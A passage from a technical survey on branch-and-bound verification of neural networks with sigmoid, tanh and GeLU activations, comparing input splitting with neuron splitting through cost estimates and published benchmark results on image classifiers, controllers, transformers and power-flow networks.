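A middle course is to recompute only the ranges that come after the split. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, do this in a verifier that they test on ReLU networks. They keep the ranges in every layer up to and including the split neuron's, and estimate the work of a split in layer k as

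Σ 2dᵢCᵢ, summed over the layers i from k + 1 to the last,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the work of one backward pass from that layer to the input. The factor 2 is there because each neuron needs a lower and an upper limit.

In a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and four hidden layers of 500 neurons, a backward pass from the output takes 2.3 million multiplications, counting one per weight and ignoring the activation functions. A pass from one neuron takes about 1.5 million in the second hidden layer, 1.8 million in the third and 2.0 million in the fourth. First-layer ranges come directly from the input box. Recomputing the ranges in the other three layers takes 1,000 passes per layer, or 5.4 billion multiplications in total, about 2,300 times the work of one output bound. After a split in the third layer, the method of Ferrari and colleagues would recompute only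 the fourth, which still takes 2.0 billion.

One input cut creates two subproblems, and the verifier computes a full set of pre-activation ranges for each. With the same number of multiplications, a verifier that does not recompute the ranges could compute about 4,700 output bounds, enough to split eleven neurons once each in every combination. If it optimises each bound over 20 steps, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the same work is enough to split only six. A GPU also runs many of the range calculations in parallel, so the difference in running time may be smaller than the difference in multiplications.

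Recomputing all the ranges is practical on a small network. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, it takes about 2.6 million multiplications, roughly as many as computing a single output bound on the image network.

Ferrari and colleagues choose which neuron to split by dividing each candidate's expected improvement by the work its split would cause, which favours splits in later layers. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, accounting for this work raised the number of verified images from 51 to 55 out of 100 and reduced the average time from 186 to 171 seconds. The layer also affects memory use, so on the same network their verifier processes between 4 and 100 subproblems at once, depending on where the split occurred.

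### Whether the extra work pays

The curvature rule allows a rough comparison of what each kind of cut achieves. If every line's error is at most Mw²/8, the computed bound on h is wrong by at most

(M/8) Σ |Aⱼ|wⱼ²,

where Aⱼ is neuron j's coefficient in the backward pass and wⱼ is the width of its range. Splitting a neuron at its midpoint removes three quarters of one term in each half. An input cut with recomputed ranges removes a smaller part of every term. In a network with one hidden layer and five inputs that contribute equally, each range shrinks by a tenth and each term by 19%. The input cut then reduces the total by more unless one neuron accounts for over a quarter of it. With thousands of inputs the comparison looks very different, as the next section shows.

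Tighter ranges help further in deeper networks because looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the ranges alone by running the same linear programming relaxation on 200 images per network with ranges from three sources. On one MNIST network, it verified 0.5% of the images with the loosest ranges, 3.5% with ranges from CROWN and 14% with ranges from an optimised version of CROWN. On six CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the loosest ranges with the tightest raised the verified share by between 0.5 and 7 percentage points. With branch-and-bound, their own verifier reached 70.5% on the MNIST network without recomputing the ranges at each split.

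These results support spending time on good ranges once, before the search begins. Wang and colleagues take this furthest on some small fully connected networks, where they use 80% of the time budget to tighten ranges with an exact solver before branching.

Doing more computation on each subproblem can also help. Ferrari and colleagues add constraints that link several ReLU neurons, which makes each bound slower to compute but reduces the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. With the BaBSR score, the constraints raised the number of verified images on the same residual network from 42 to 47 and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. They find the constraints most worthwhile on larger and less heavily regularised networks, where each additional split achieves little.

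All of this evidence comes from ReLU networks. In their ablation tests, Shi and colleagues varied GenBaB's choice of neuron and branching point, but not its rule of leaving the other ranges unchanged. Two differences make the ReLU finding hard to apply to smooth activations. First, a ReLU split removes the neuron's entire relaxation gap, whereas a split of a smooth neuron always leaves part of it. A cut at 0 removes over 90% of the gap for GeLU on [−4, 4], but less than 40% for sigmoid on [−10, 10]. Where much of the gap remains, a split that leaves the other ranges unchanged achieves less, which favours doing more work on each subproblem. Second, recomputing the ranges takes more work with smooth activations. A ReLU neuron that is already passing or blocking needs no new range, because its line is exact in every later subproblem, while a sigmoid, tanh or GeLU neuron always has an error that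 a narrower range could reduce.

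## How the work grows with the number of inputs and neurons

Each cut replaces one subproblem with two, so a search tree with k cuts on every path ends with 2^k subproblems. For input splitting, k depends mainly on the number of inputs, while for pre-activation splitting it depends on how many neurons noticeably loosen the bound.

### How little one input contributes to a range

Take a first-layer neuron with weights Wᵢ, and suppose that all inputs have intervals of the same width. Bisecting input i narrows the neuron's range by the fraction

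|Wᵢ| / (2 Σⱼ |Wⱼ|).

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If their weights are equal in size, one input cut narrows a neuron's pre-activation range by 1/1,568, or 0.064%, while cutting the range at its midpoint narrows it by 50%. Narrowing the range by 1% through input cuts takes 16 cuts on each path and leaves 65,536 boxes, and halving it takes cuts on all 784 inputs.

Unequal weights make this less extreme. If ten pixels accounted for half the total weight, bisecting those ten would narrow the range by a quarter and produce 1,024 boxes. However, other neurons may depend mainly on other pixels.

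An input cut also narrows the range of every other neuron that depends on that input. The curvature rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of when these small reductions add up to more than a neuron cut removes. A neuron's error limit is proportional to the square of its range, so with d equally weighted inputs, cutting one input at its midpoint removes about 1/d of the total error limit. If N neurons contribute equally to that total, cutting one neuron's range at its midpoint removes 3/(4N) of it. The neuron cut therefore removes more when N is below about 3d/4, which is 588 neurons for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

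### One neuron cut or 2^d boxes

The GeLU example with one input shows how quickly the number of boxes can grow. Replace its input x by the mean of d inputs, each between −1 and 1:

z₁ = z₂ = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d.

As before, both pre-activation ranges are [−1, 1], the output GeLU(z₁) − GeLU(z₂) is always 0, and the verifier has to prove that the output stays below 0.1.

A neuron split takes the same work as before. For any d, cutting z₁ at 0 and adjusting the second neuron's tangent still gives an upper bound of 0.075 in both halves.

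With input splitting, both ranges have width 2 − k/d after one cut in each of k inputs. A second cut of the same input narrows them half as much as the first. No pair of valid lines can complete the proof while the chord rises 0.1 or more above the curve, so the width has to fall to about 1.02 around z = 0, where GeLU bends most, and to about 1.12 near the ends of [−1, 1]. No single cut narrows the ranges by more than 1/d, so every path through the search must contain at least 0.87d cuts. Bisecting every input once is always sufficient, because it leaves ranges of width 1, on which the curvature rule limits the error to 0.0997.

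| Inputs d | Subproblems with one neuron cut | Boxes with input splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 2 | between 262,144 and 1,048,576 |
| 784 | 2 | more than 2^680 |

The neuron cut divides the input box along the slanted plane x₁ + … + x_d = 0. Input cuts are always parallel to the faces of the box, so the verifier needs very many of them to separate inputs with a high mean from inputs with a low mean. This example favours neuron splitting as much as possible, because the output depends on the inputs only through a single weighted sum.

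### Two inputs and 47 neurons

The advantage shifts to input splitting in a network with 2 inputs and one hidden layer of 47 neurons. Bisecting both inputs gives four boxes, and in each box all 47 ranges are exactly half as wide, whatever the weights. Halving the same ranges by splitting neurons takes 47 splits on every path of the search tree, which gives up to 2^47 combinations, or about 141 trillion. Ugare and colleagues give the same worst case for ReLU networks, 2^N calls to the bounding method for N neurons. A good choice of neurons avoids most of these calls. In a worked example with four ReLUs, their verifier ends with 5 subproblems instead of 16.

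Almost all of the 2^47 combinations contain no input. In the plane of the two inputs, each cut zⱼ = pⱼ is a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. For 47 lines that is 1,129. If the verifier cuts every original range at its midpoint, the number is at most 94. The centre of the input box always gives the midpoint of each range, so all 47 lines pass through that one point.

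Splitting the pre-activation range of each of the N neurons in the first layer once gives 2^N combinations of ranges. With n inputs, the number of combinations that can contain an input point is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, 0) to C(N, n). If N is no larger than n, all 2^N combinations may contain input points. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and 5 inputs, so at most 2.4 million of its 2^50 combinations can contain an input point. Bisecting each of the 5 inputs once gives 32 boxes.

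The verifier saves work only if it detects the empty combinations. For cuts in the first layer, a linear program can detect them because each condition is a linear inequality in the inputs. GenBaB's Lagrange multipliers can also rule them out, provided the verifier finds suitable values. If the conditions contradict one another, some weighted sum of them is positive over the whole input box, and scaling up the multipliers in that sum raises the lower bound without limit. Cuts in later layers are harder to check because they correspond to curved boundaries in the input space.

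### The peaks experiment

Schweidtmann and Mitsos sampled the peaks function at 500 points, trained tanh networks of different widths and kept the one with the lowest test error, which had 47 neurons. They then searched for the network's minimum to within 10⁻⁴. The reduced-space formulation, where the solver can branch only on the inputs, has 2 variables, compared with 101 variables and 99 equations in the full-space formulation.

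The table gives the running time and the number of iterations. The first four rows write tanh in terms of exponentials, which BARON required.

| Tanh | BARON, full space | MAiNGO, full space | MAiNGO, reduced space |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) | 1,727 s, 55,047 | numerical overflow | 18.61 s, 8,825 |
| (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) | 387 s, 13,329 | numerical overflow | 23.06 s, 17,785 |
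| 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) | 21.08 s, 1,223 | numerical overflow | 0.73 s, 933 |
| (1 − e^(−2z))/(1 + e^(−2z)) | unsolved after 100,000 s, 2,732,488 | numerical overflow | 10.50 s, 11,857 |
| Exact envelopes | – | 84.19 s, 1 | 0.44 s, 207 |

With exact envelopes, MAiNGO needed over 190 times less CPU time in the reduced space than in the full space. The full-space run finished after a single iteration, apparently without branching, so the choice of branching variable can't explain the difference and the result doesn't support branching on the inputs. The one full-space iteration took 84 seconds, while a reduced-space iteration took about 0.002 seconds. The full-space run solved 1 subproblem and the reduced-space run solved 207.

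The comparison with BARON is similarly ambiguous. With the third formula, the two solvers needed a similar number of iterations (1,223 and 933), but BARON took 29 times as long. With the second, BARON took 17 times as long despite needing fewer iterations. With the other two formulas, the reduced-space solver needed far fewer iterations. The solvers also differ in their relaxations and in the work they do per iteration, so these counts are only a rough guide to the effect of branching.

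MAiNGO branched in both spaces on two of the engineering problems. On the fermentation problem, with 3 inputs, it needed 157 iterations in the full space and 57 in the reduced space. On the compressor problem, it reached the time limit after 846,124 iterations in the full space but finished after 81 in the reduced space.

Even these results don't isolate the effect of choosing different branching variables. The change of formulation also shrinks the linear programs, replaces many separate relaxations with one for the whole network, and means the local search no longer has to satisfy the network equations. Schweidtmann and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to the smaller problem size. MAiNGO's rule of bisecting the longest edge may also work poorly in the full space, because it can select a neuron variable that has a wide interval but hardly affects the bound. A cleaner experiment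 would use the same formulation and solver and change only the variables on which the solver may branch.

In further runs on the peaks function with one hidden layer, the reduced-space running time rose steadily with the number of neurons but stayed below 10 seconds up to 700 neurons. In the full space, MAiNGO failed to solve most networks with more than 100 neurons within 100,000 seconds. BARON showed no clear trend. It failed with 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons but performed well with 700.

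Adding layers increased the running time much more. With 20 neurons per layer, the reduced-space running time grew roughly exponentially from one layer to six, although the number of inputs stayed at two. The bounds loosen from layer to layer, a problem that Witte and colleagues later reduced by tightening the ranges. Most of the full-space runs on these deeper networks did not finish.

### Adding one internal variable

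A later experiment comes closer to testing the choice of branching variable. In *Deterministic Global Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks Embedded* (2020), Doncevic, Schweidtmann and colleagues used MAiNGO to control a simulated chemical reactor. At every step, the solver chooses the next few flow rates so that the product's concentration follows a target. A small network predicts the concentration one step ahead and takes its earlier predictions as inputs for later steps.

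In the reduced space, the solver can branch only on the flow rates. Doncevic and colleagues added one variable for the predicted concentration at a single later step, and an equation linking it to the network, so that the solver could branch on that internal value too. They tried different steps and reported the largest saving for a prediction 15 steps ahead.

| Flow rates to choose | Reduction in CPU time |
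|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 91.3% |
| 4 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% |

The saving grows with the number of inputs. This fits the example with the mean of d inputs, because all the flow rates influence the added variable, and one split of its interval can replace splits of several inputs. Part of the gain may come from tighter relaxations, since the solver can now relax the predictions before and after the added variable separately. Still, the results suggest that a mixed strategy can outperform branching on the inputs alone, even with five inputs or fewer.

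Doncevic and colleagues also found that the weights of a network can matter more than its size. They trained 200 networks with 5 to 30 hidden neurons for the same reactor. On a test problem with a prediction 8 steps ahead, the average solution time was 12,408 CPU seconds, but the fastest network, which was also one of the smallest, took 0.919. They attributed the variation to the tightness of the relaxations, which depends strongly on the weights.

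### Controllers with few inputs

A neural controller often has only a few inputs, such as the position and velocity of the machine it controls. Xiang and Johnson note in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) that controllers for complex systems often use tanh or sigmoid. Their method covers the controller's input set with boxes and bounds its output on each one. It then uses these bounds and the equations of motion to enclose every state the system can reach.

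The number of boxes depends on where the method places them. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) uses the example of a robotic arm with two joint angles as inputs. A uniform grid with 128 intervals per angle used 16,384 boxes and took 4.43 seconds. For the same tolerance, a method that used 1,000 simulated outputs to decide where to refine needed 397 boxes and 0.14 seconds. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) explains that this approach saves work because it stops refining boxes once they are fine enough.

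*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) presents a method that splits an input box further only when the box's output comes close to the unsafe region. On a network with 2 inputs and five hidden layers of 10 neurons each, the method proved safety with 4,095 boxes, which was 3.67% of the number in a uniform grid, and took 7.28% of the uniform grid's time.

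If the resolution has to stay the same, such savings matter less than the number of inputs. A grid with 128 intervals per input has 2^14 boxes for two inputs and 2^42, about 4.4 trillion, for six. A method that needed only 2.4% of the boxes for six inputs would still have to process over 100 billion.

Sometimes very few boxes are enough. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that splitting a two-input controller's input set into 16 parts gave bounds twice as tight as those of Reach-SDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, in a tenth of the time. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) recommends such partitions particularly for large but low-dimensional input sets.

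Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, give more detailed counts. Their verifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the output, a limit on how fast it can change, and uses it to bound each box:

h(x) ≥ h(centre) − (L/2) × diagonal of the box.

The verifier computes L once and can reuse it for every smaller box, so each new bound takes only one evaluation of the network. The method assumes that the activation function's slope stays between 0 and some maximum. This holds for sigmoid and tanh but not for GeLU, whose slope can be negative.

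The verifier was tested on a moving mass with two inputs, position and velocity. The controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Following the system for five time steps required solving 20 minimisation problems. The table lists the total number of branches and the running time.

| Version | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,100, 0.99 s | 4,300, 1.20 s | 8,800, 1.52 s |
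| With refined bounds | 500, 1.06 s | 2,300, 1.57 s | 5,200, 2.38 s |
| Network trained for a lower Lipschitz constant | 200, 0.95 s | 1,500, 1.06 s | 2,900, 1.23 s |

The refined version divides each box into four and takes the lowest of the four bounds. It needs fewer branches but more time, because each branch is quick to process. Retraining the controller to change more slowly cut the number of branches by at least about two thirds.

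Entesari and colleagues also analysed a quadrotor over 12 steps, with a network of 6 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Three of the six intervals in the starting box are 0.0002 wide, so the problem starts out nearly three-dimensional. The method encloses the reachable states in rotated boxes, aligned with the directions in which simulated states vary most, and cuts along those directions. Rotation can make input splitting behave more like neuron splitting, because a cut along a rotated axis depends on several of the original inputs.

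Results on small controllers show that input splitting is practical with two inputs, but these experiments compare ways of dividing the input set, not input splitting with neuron splitting. Entesari and colleagues also don't name the activation function of the networks they tested. Other control problems need far more boxes. The stability proofs of Zhou and colleagues, for example, took millions.

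### The cluster effect

The cluster effect, the pile-up of small boxes around a minimum, arises because h is almost flat there. The solver needs very accurate bounds to tell the box containing the minimum from those nearby, and it has to keep splitting all of them until it has such bounds. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) credits Du and Kearfott with the first study of this effect.

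*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) relates the size of the cluster to the convergence order, which describes how fast a bound's error falls as the box shrinks. A Lipschitz bound has order 1, so halving the box halves the error. Linear relaxations of smooth activations have order 2 if the verifier recomputes the pre-activation ranges.

Suppose that h rises by ar² at a distance r from its minimum, and that the bound on a box with diagonal D is too low by aD². Then the solver can't discard boxes within about D of the minimum. With n inputs and boxes of width w, D is w√n, so the number of boxes left is roughly the volume of a ball of radius w√n divided by the volume of one box. This estimate is the same for every w.

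With a bound of order 1, the number of boxes in the cluster also grows as the boxes shrink, in proportion to D^(−n/2). A tolerance 100 times smaller therefore requires 10^n times as many boxes.

| Inputs | Order 2: boxes left at each size | Order 1: growth when the tolerance is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 6 | 100 times |
| 5 | about 290 | 100,000 times |
| 10 | about 255,000 | 10 billion times |

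In the moving-mass test, making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the number of branches only eightfold, possibly because many of the minima lay on the edge of the input box. There, h can rise in proportion to the distance from the minimum. When it does, a bound of order 1 leaves a roughly constant number of boxes at each size.

A verifier only needs to prove that the minimum is positive, not find its exact value. If the minimum is 0.5, the search can stop while the boxes are still large. If it is 0.0005, the verifier needs bounds 1,000 times as accurate around the minimum, and the cluster of boxes there has more time to grow before the search stops.

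The effect is worse when h rises steeply in some directions and slowly in others. Dym warns that a bound of order 2 can then still require a very large amount of work. The network that takes the mean of d inputs is an extreme case. Its output doesn't change along directions that keep the mean constant, so the boxes the verifier can't discard fill a slab across the whole input region. Splitting z₁ avoids this because it divides the region only along the direction in which the output changes.

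Smooth activations offer a way to reduce the cluster that ReLU doesn't. Let L₂ be a limit on how fast the gradient of h can change, and consider a box whose centre is at most r from its corners. If the box contains a minimum of h in the interior of the input region, the gradient there is 0, so the value at the centre exceeds the minimum by at most (L₂/2)r². The verifier can therefore discard the box if

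h(centre) > (L₂/2)r²,

because a minimum inside it would have to be positive. If all boxes pass this test, the property holds. Dym calls this a quasi-lower bound, since it may exceed the true minimum over a box that doesn't contain the overall minimum. It has order 2 but needs only one evaluation of h per box, and Dym adapts it to minima on the boundary. A ReLU network generally has no such limit L₂ because its gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches between its two pieces.

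A better bound reduces the number of boxes, but the worst case remains exponential in the number of inputs. Dym considers this probably unavoidable, because minimising a function over a box is NP-hard. Pre-activation splitting has a similar worst case, which is exponential in the number of neurons that the verifier has to split.

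## What pre-activation splitting achieves on networks with many inputs

Pre-activation splitting should have its largest advantage on image classifiers because they have many inputs, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Most of the evidence on smooth networks of this kind comes from Shi and colleagues, who ran their verifier GenBaB with and without branching.

### CIFAR-10 classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks adversarially, to correctly classify images that an attack had altered to mislead them. A network without such training usually misclassifies images after tiny changes, so there is no robustness to prove unless ε is much smaller. As in the tests of GenBaB's branching rules, ε was 1/255 and the verifier had 300 seconds per image.

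A score of 58 in these tests means that the verifier proved 58 of 100 images that are hard for bound propagation, not 58% of all images. The same filter had already removed images that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could break. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a small step in a direction that lowers h, and it may have missed counterexamples for some of the remaining images. Comparisons between networks are only rough because each network has its own 100 images.

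The version without branching already optimises its bounding lines, so the difference between the two scores comes from branching. The last column of the table shows that difference divided by the number of images still unproved before branching.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Proved without branching | Proved with branching | Share of remaining images proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 400 | 28 | 58 | 42% |
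| Sigmoid 4×500 | 2,000 | 16 | 24 | 10% |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 600 | 43 | 64 | 37% |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 1,200 | 39 | 50 | 18% |
| Tanh 4×100 | 400 | 25 | 49 | 32% |
| Tanh 6×100 | 600 | 6 | 10 | 4% |
| GeLU 4×100 | 400 | 44 | 82 | 68% |
| GeLU 4×200 | 800 | 33 | 65 | 48% |
| GeLU 4×500 | 2,000 | 27 | 39 | 16% |

Branching helps on all nine networks, but much less on the wide ones. With four layers of GeLU neurons, it proves 68% of the remaining images at width 100 and 16% at width 500. This would be expected if more neurons loosen the bound in a wider network, because each split then removes a smaller part of the error. The effect of depth is less clear. Increasing the number of layers from four to six hardly changes the share for sigmoid, but reduces it from 32% to 4% for tanh. With only one trained network of each size, this difference could be due to chance in training.

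PRIMA's tighter relaxation did not replace branching here, since it proved none of the images on the six sigmoid and tanh networks.

Relative gains were largest on networks with a sine activation, which some researchers use to represent images and scenes. Branching raised the score from 4 to 60 at 4×100, from 2 to 35 at 4×200 and from 4 to 22 at 4×500. Sine rises and falls repeatedly, so two straight lines enclose it very loosely over a wide range, and narrowing the range can remove much of the gap between them.

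Shi and colleagues also tested a more realistic image classifier, a residual network with GeLU activations, two residual blocks and convolutional layers. They trained it with perturbations of 2/255. The number of proved images rose from 24 to 74, but they do not state how many images they tested, so it is unclear how many remained unproved.

### Larger perturbations

A larger ε widens the input box and therefore every pre-activation range. The table gives the number of images verified for 4×100 networks, without and with branching.

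| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| GeLU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

For GeLU, branching adds 26 verified images at 2/255 but only one at 8/255. Shi and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that GeLU's output has no upper limit, so its relaxation gap keeps growing as the range widens, whereas sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1. Another is that few provable images were left, but the paper doesn't report how many images were tested at the larger perturbations. If only about 36 passed the filter at 8/255, almost no images were left for branching to verify. If 100 passed, branching failed on 65 of them.

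The sigmoid network still gains 21 images at 8/255, so a large perturbation doesn't by itself make branching useless.

### MNIST classifiers and a warning about soundness

The MNIST networks come from earlier work. For these networks, Shi and colleagues used the first 100 test images without removing the easy ones, and compared GenBaB with other tools, including VeriNet and the refinement method of Wu and colleagues. ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The last column gives the number of images for which PGD found no counterexample.

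| Network | ε | VeriNet | Wu and colleagues | GenBaB without branching | GenBaB | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 56 | 96 (disputed) | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | – | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 31 | – | 65 | 65 | 94 |
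| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 30 | – | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 16 | – | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | – | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Branching proves at most 9 more images on any of these networks, and none on sigmoid 9×100 or tanh 6×100. The gains look smaller than on CIFAR-10 partly because the 100 images include easy ones that need no branching. But branching also proved a smaller share of the images that had neither a proof nor a known counterexample beforehand. It proved 32 of 213 such images (15%) across the eight networks, compared with 28% across the nine CIFAR-10 networks in the first table.

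Shi and colleagues think that on the two networks without any gain, the initial bounds are too loose on the remaining images, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness. Looser initial bounds can greatly increase the number of subproblems. Suppose every cut raises the bound by 0.1 in both halves. If the bound starts at −1, the verifier needs about ten cuts on every path, which produce 1,024 subproblems, but if it starts at −3, the verifier needs about thirty, which produce over a billion.

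VeriNet's scores suggest that the quality of the bounds can matter more than whether a tool branches. On the three tanh networks it could handle, VeriNet verified fewer than half as many images as GenBaB did with its branching turned off. On the sigmoid networks, their scores were close. VeriNet has no scores for ConvSmall because it relies on a commercial solver, and Shi and colleagues could not get a licence for networks of that size.

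The figure of 96 for Wu and colleagues exceeds the limit of 92 set by attacks, so at least 4 of those proofs must be wrong if both tests used the same images and perturbation. The other three figures stay below their limits, but the same fault may have affected them, and Shi and colleagues put a question mark against the whole row.

The CIFAR-10 tests offer no such check on GenBaB or any other tool. The filter removes every image with a known counterexample, so a faulty verifier could claim 100 proofs and no known counterexample would contradict them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues give the same warning about a transformer benchmark with a similar filter in their report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition's SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, but its networks use ReLU, so it cannot reveal errors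 in how a verifier handles sigmoid, tanh or GeLU.

### LSTMs, transformers and power flow

Branching improved scores only slightly on LSTMs, which contain sigmoid, tanh and products but no ReLU. On an MNIST network, the score rose from 82 to 84, and the attack set a limit of 98. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the scores rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, each out of 100.

The gains on vision transformers were far larger, but these networks contain ReLU as well as smooth operations. So Shi and colleagues also ran the verifier with branching only on the ReLU neurons.

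| Transformer | No branching | ReLU only | All nonlinear operations | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 attention heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 attention heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 attention heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 attention heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Branching on all operations adds 220 proofs across the four networks, and branching on ReLU alone adds 213 of them. The transformer results therefore strongly support splitting neurons, but they are only weak evidence for splitting neurons with smooth activations.

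Another test used three MNIST networks with a single attention layer, which earlier researchers had verified with bounds designed for softmax. Branching raised the number of images verified, out of 500, from 444 to 450 on the smallest network, from 388 to 455 on the next and from 176 to 232 on the largest. On the largest network, the softmax bounds had verified 206, more than GenBaB without branching but fewer than GenBaB with it.

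The power-flow benchmark is closer to an engineering application. A network receives the power demand across an electrical grid and predicts how to run the power plants. The verifier has to prove that the prediction doesn't violate the grid's constraints by more than a set tolerance. They include limits on generation, voltage and the power a line can carry.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the part of the network that makes the prediction contains only ReLU. The smooth functions (sigmoid, sine, cosine and squares) are in a second part, which calculates how far the prediction violates the constraints. The benchmark's designers added this part because the format for writing properties did not support trigonometric functions.

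An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems. Shi and colleagues proved 16 of the other 22 without branching and all 22 with it. When the verifier branched only on ReLU neurons, it proved 18 problems if it chose the neurons with its usual score for ReLU networks, and 21 if it chose them with BBPS. The better choice of neurons therefore gained three proofs, and branching on the smooth functions as well gained only one more.

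The clearest evidence that splitting smooth neurons helps therefore comes from the fully connected networks and the GeLU residual network, where the gains cannot be due to ReLU.

### The missing comparison with input splitting

All of these tests compare branching on neurons with no branching, and none of the tables in Shi and colleagues has a row for input splitting. Branching also gets more running time in this comparison. The version without branching can't use the rest of the 300 seconds once its bounds stop improving, whereas GenBaB verifies more images as the time limit rises. An input-splitting verifier would also use the remaining time, but the experiments don't show how many images it would verify.

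The number is probably small. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for image classification. By the rough estimate in the previous section, one neuron cut on a CIFAR-10 network removes more error than one input cut if fewer than about 2,300 neurons contribute equally. The fully connected networks here have only 400 to 2,000 neurons. Recomputing every neuron's range after each input cut would also leave time for far fewer subproblems.

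No direct comparison of input splitting and pre-activation splitting seems to have been published for a sigmoid, tanh or GeLU network with hundreds of inputs. The omission is understandable, but the argument for pre-activation splitting on image classifiers with smooth activations still rests partly on theory and on experience with ReLU.

The verification competitions come close to providing one, since they run many tools on the same problems. The 2026 edition included several benchmarks with smooth functions:

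| Benchmark | Smooth functions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | softmax | 3,072 |
| Distribution shift | sigmoid | 792 |
| Power flow | sigmoid, trigonometric functions | 22 to 402 |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | sigmoid | 1 to 308 |

The networks in the distribution-shift benchmark have 792 inputs, but an input-splitting verifier may have far fewer to split. The benchmark uses the sheared MNIST digits of Wu and colleagues, where the original image stays fixed and only the inputs that describe the shear vary.

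The competing tools also branch in different ways. The winner, α,β-CROWN, includes GenBaB. PyRAT, in third place, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, in sixth, splits inputs and neurons together. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in ninth place, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without branching.

The scores don't show the effect of these choices separately, because the tools also differ in their bounds, attacks and hardware. For example, Agate splits only inputs and came last, but it also uses basic interval arithmetic for its bounds, and a late bug made some of its counterexamples invalid. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about input splitting. The 2025 competition had the same limitation, because each of the eight teams chose its own tool's settings (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International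 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The closest controlled experiment concerns neural controllers with few inputs. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify systems in which a network steers a vehicle or another machine over many time steps. Their tool, CLIPPER, joins all the steps into one calculation. It can then split the initial state, which is ordinary input splitting, or the state at a later step.

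Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER once splitting only the initial state and once splitting later states as well. Both versions stopped at 96 subproblems. The table gives the volume of the box that encloses all possible final states, where a smaller volume means a tighter bound.

| System | State variables | Initial state only | Later states as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶, 86 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶, 108 s |
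| Attitude control | 6 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷, 2,272 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷, 2,619 s |

Splitting later states reduced the volume of the box by a factor of 1.4 for the unicycle and 1.7 for attitude control. These factors overstate the difference a little, because volume multiplies the improvements in all the state variables. On average, each side of the box became only about 8% shorter. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively, and that time could have been spent on more subproblems with input splitting.

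This agrees with the reactor experiment of Doncevic and colleagues, where one extra internal variable saved most of the work. But a later state is not the pre-activation of a single neuron, and both experiments have far fewer inputs than the 784 of an MNIST image.

A verifier can use both kinds of split. *BernBRS* (2026) describes a tool for networks with polynomial activations. The tool estimates how much each cut would reduce the remaining error. If an input has the highest score, it cuts the input box in two. If neurons score higher, it splits several of them together, using samples to find a narrow central interval for each. Dividing p neurons independently into three intervals each would create 3^p subproblems (243 for five neurons), but the tool nests the restrictions, which limits the number to 2p + 1 (11 for five neurons).

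## Whether repeated splitting must reach an answer

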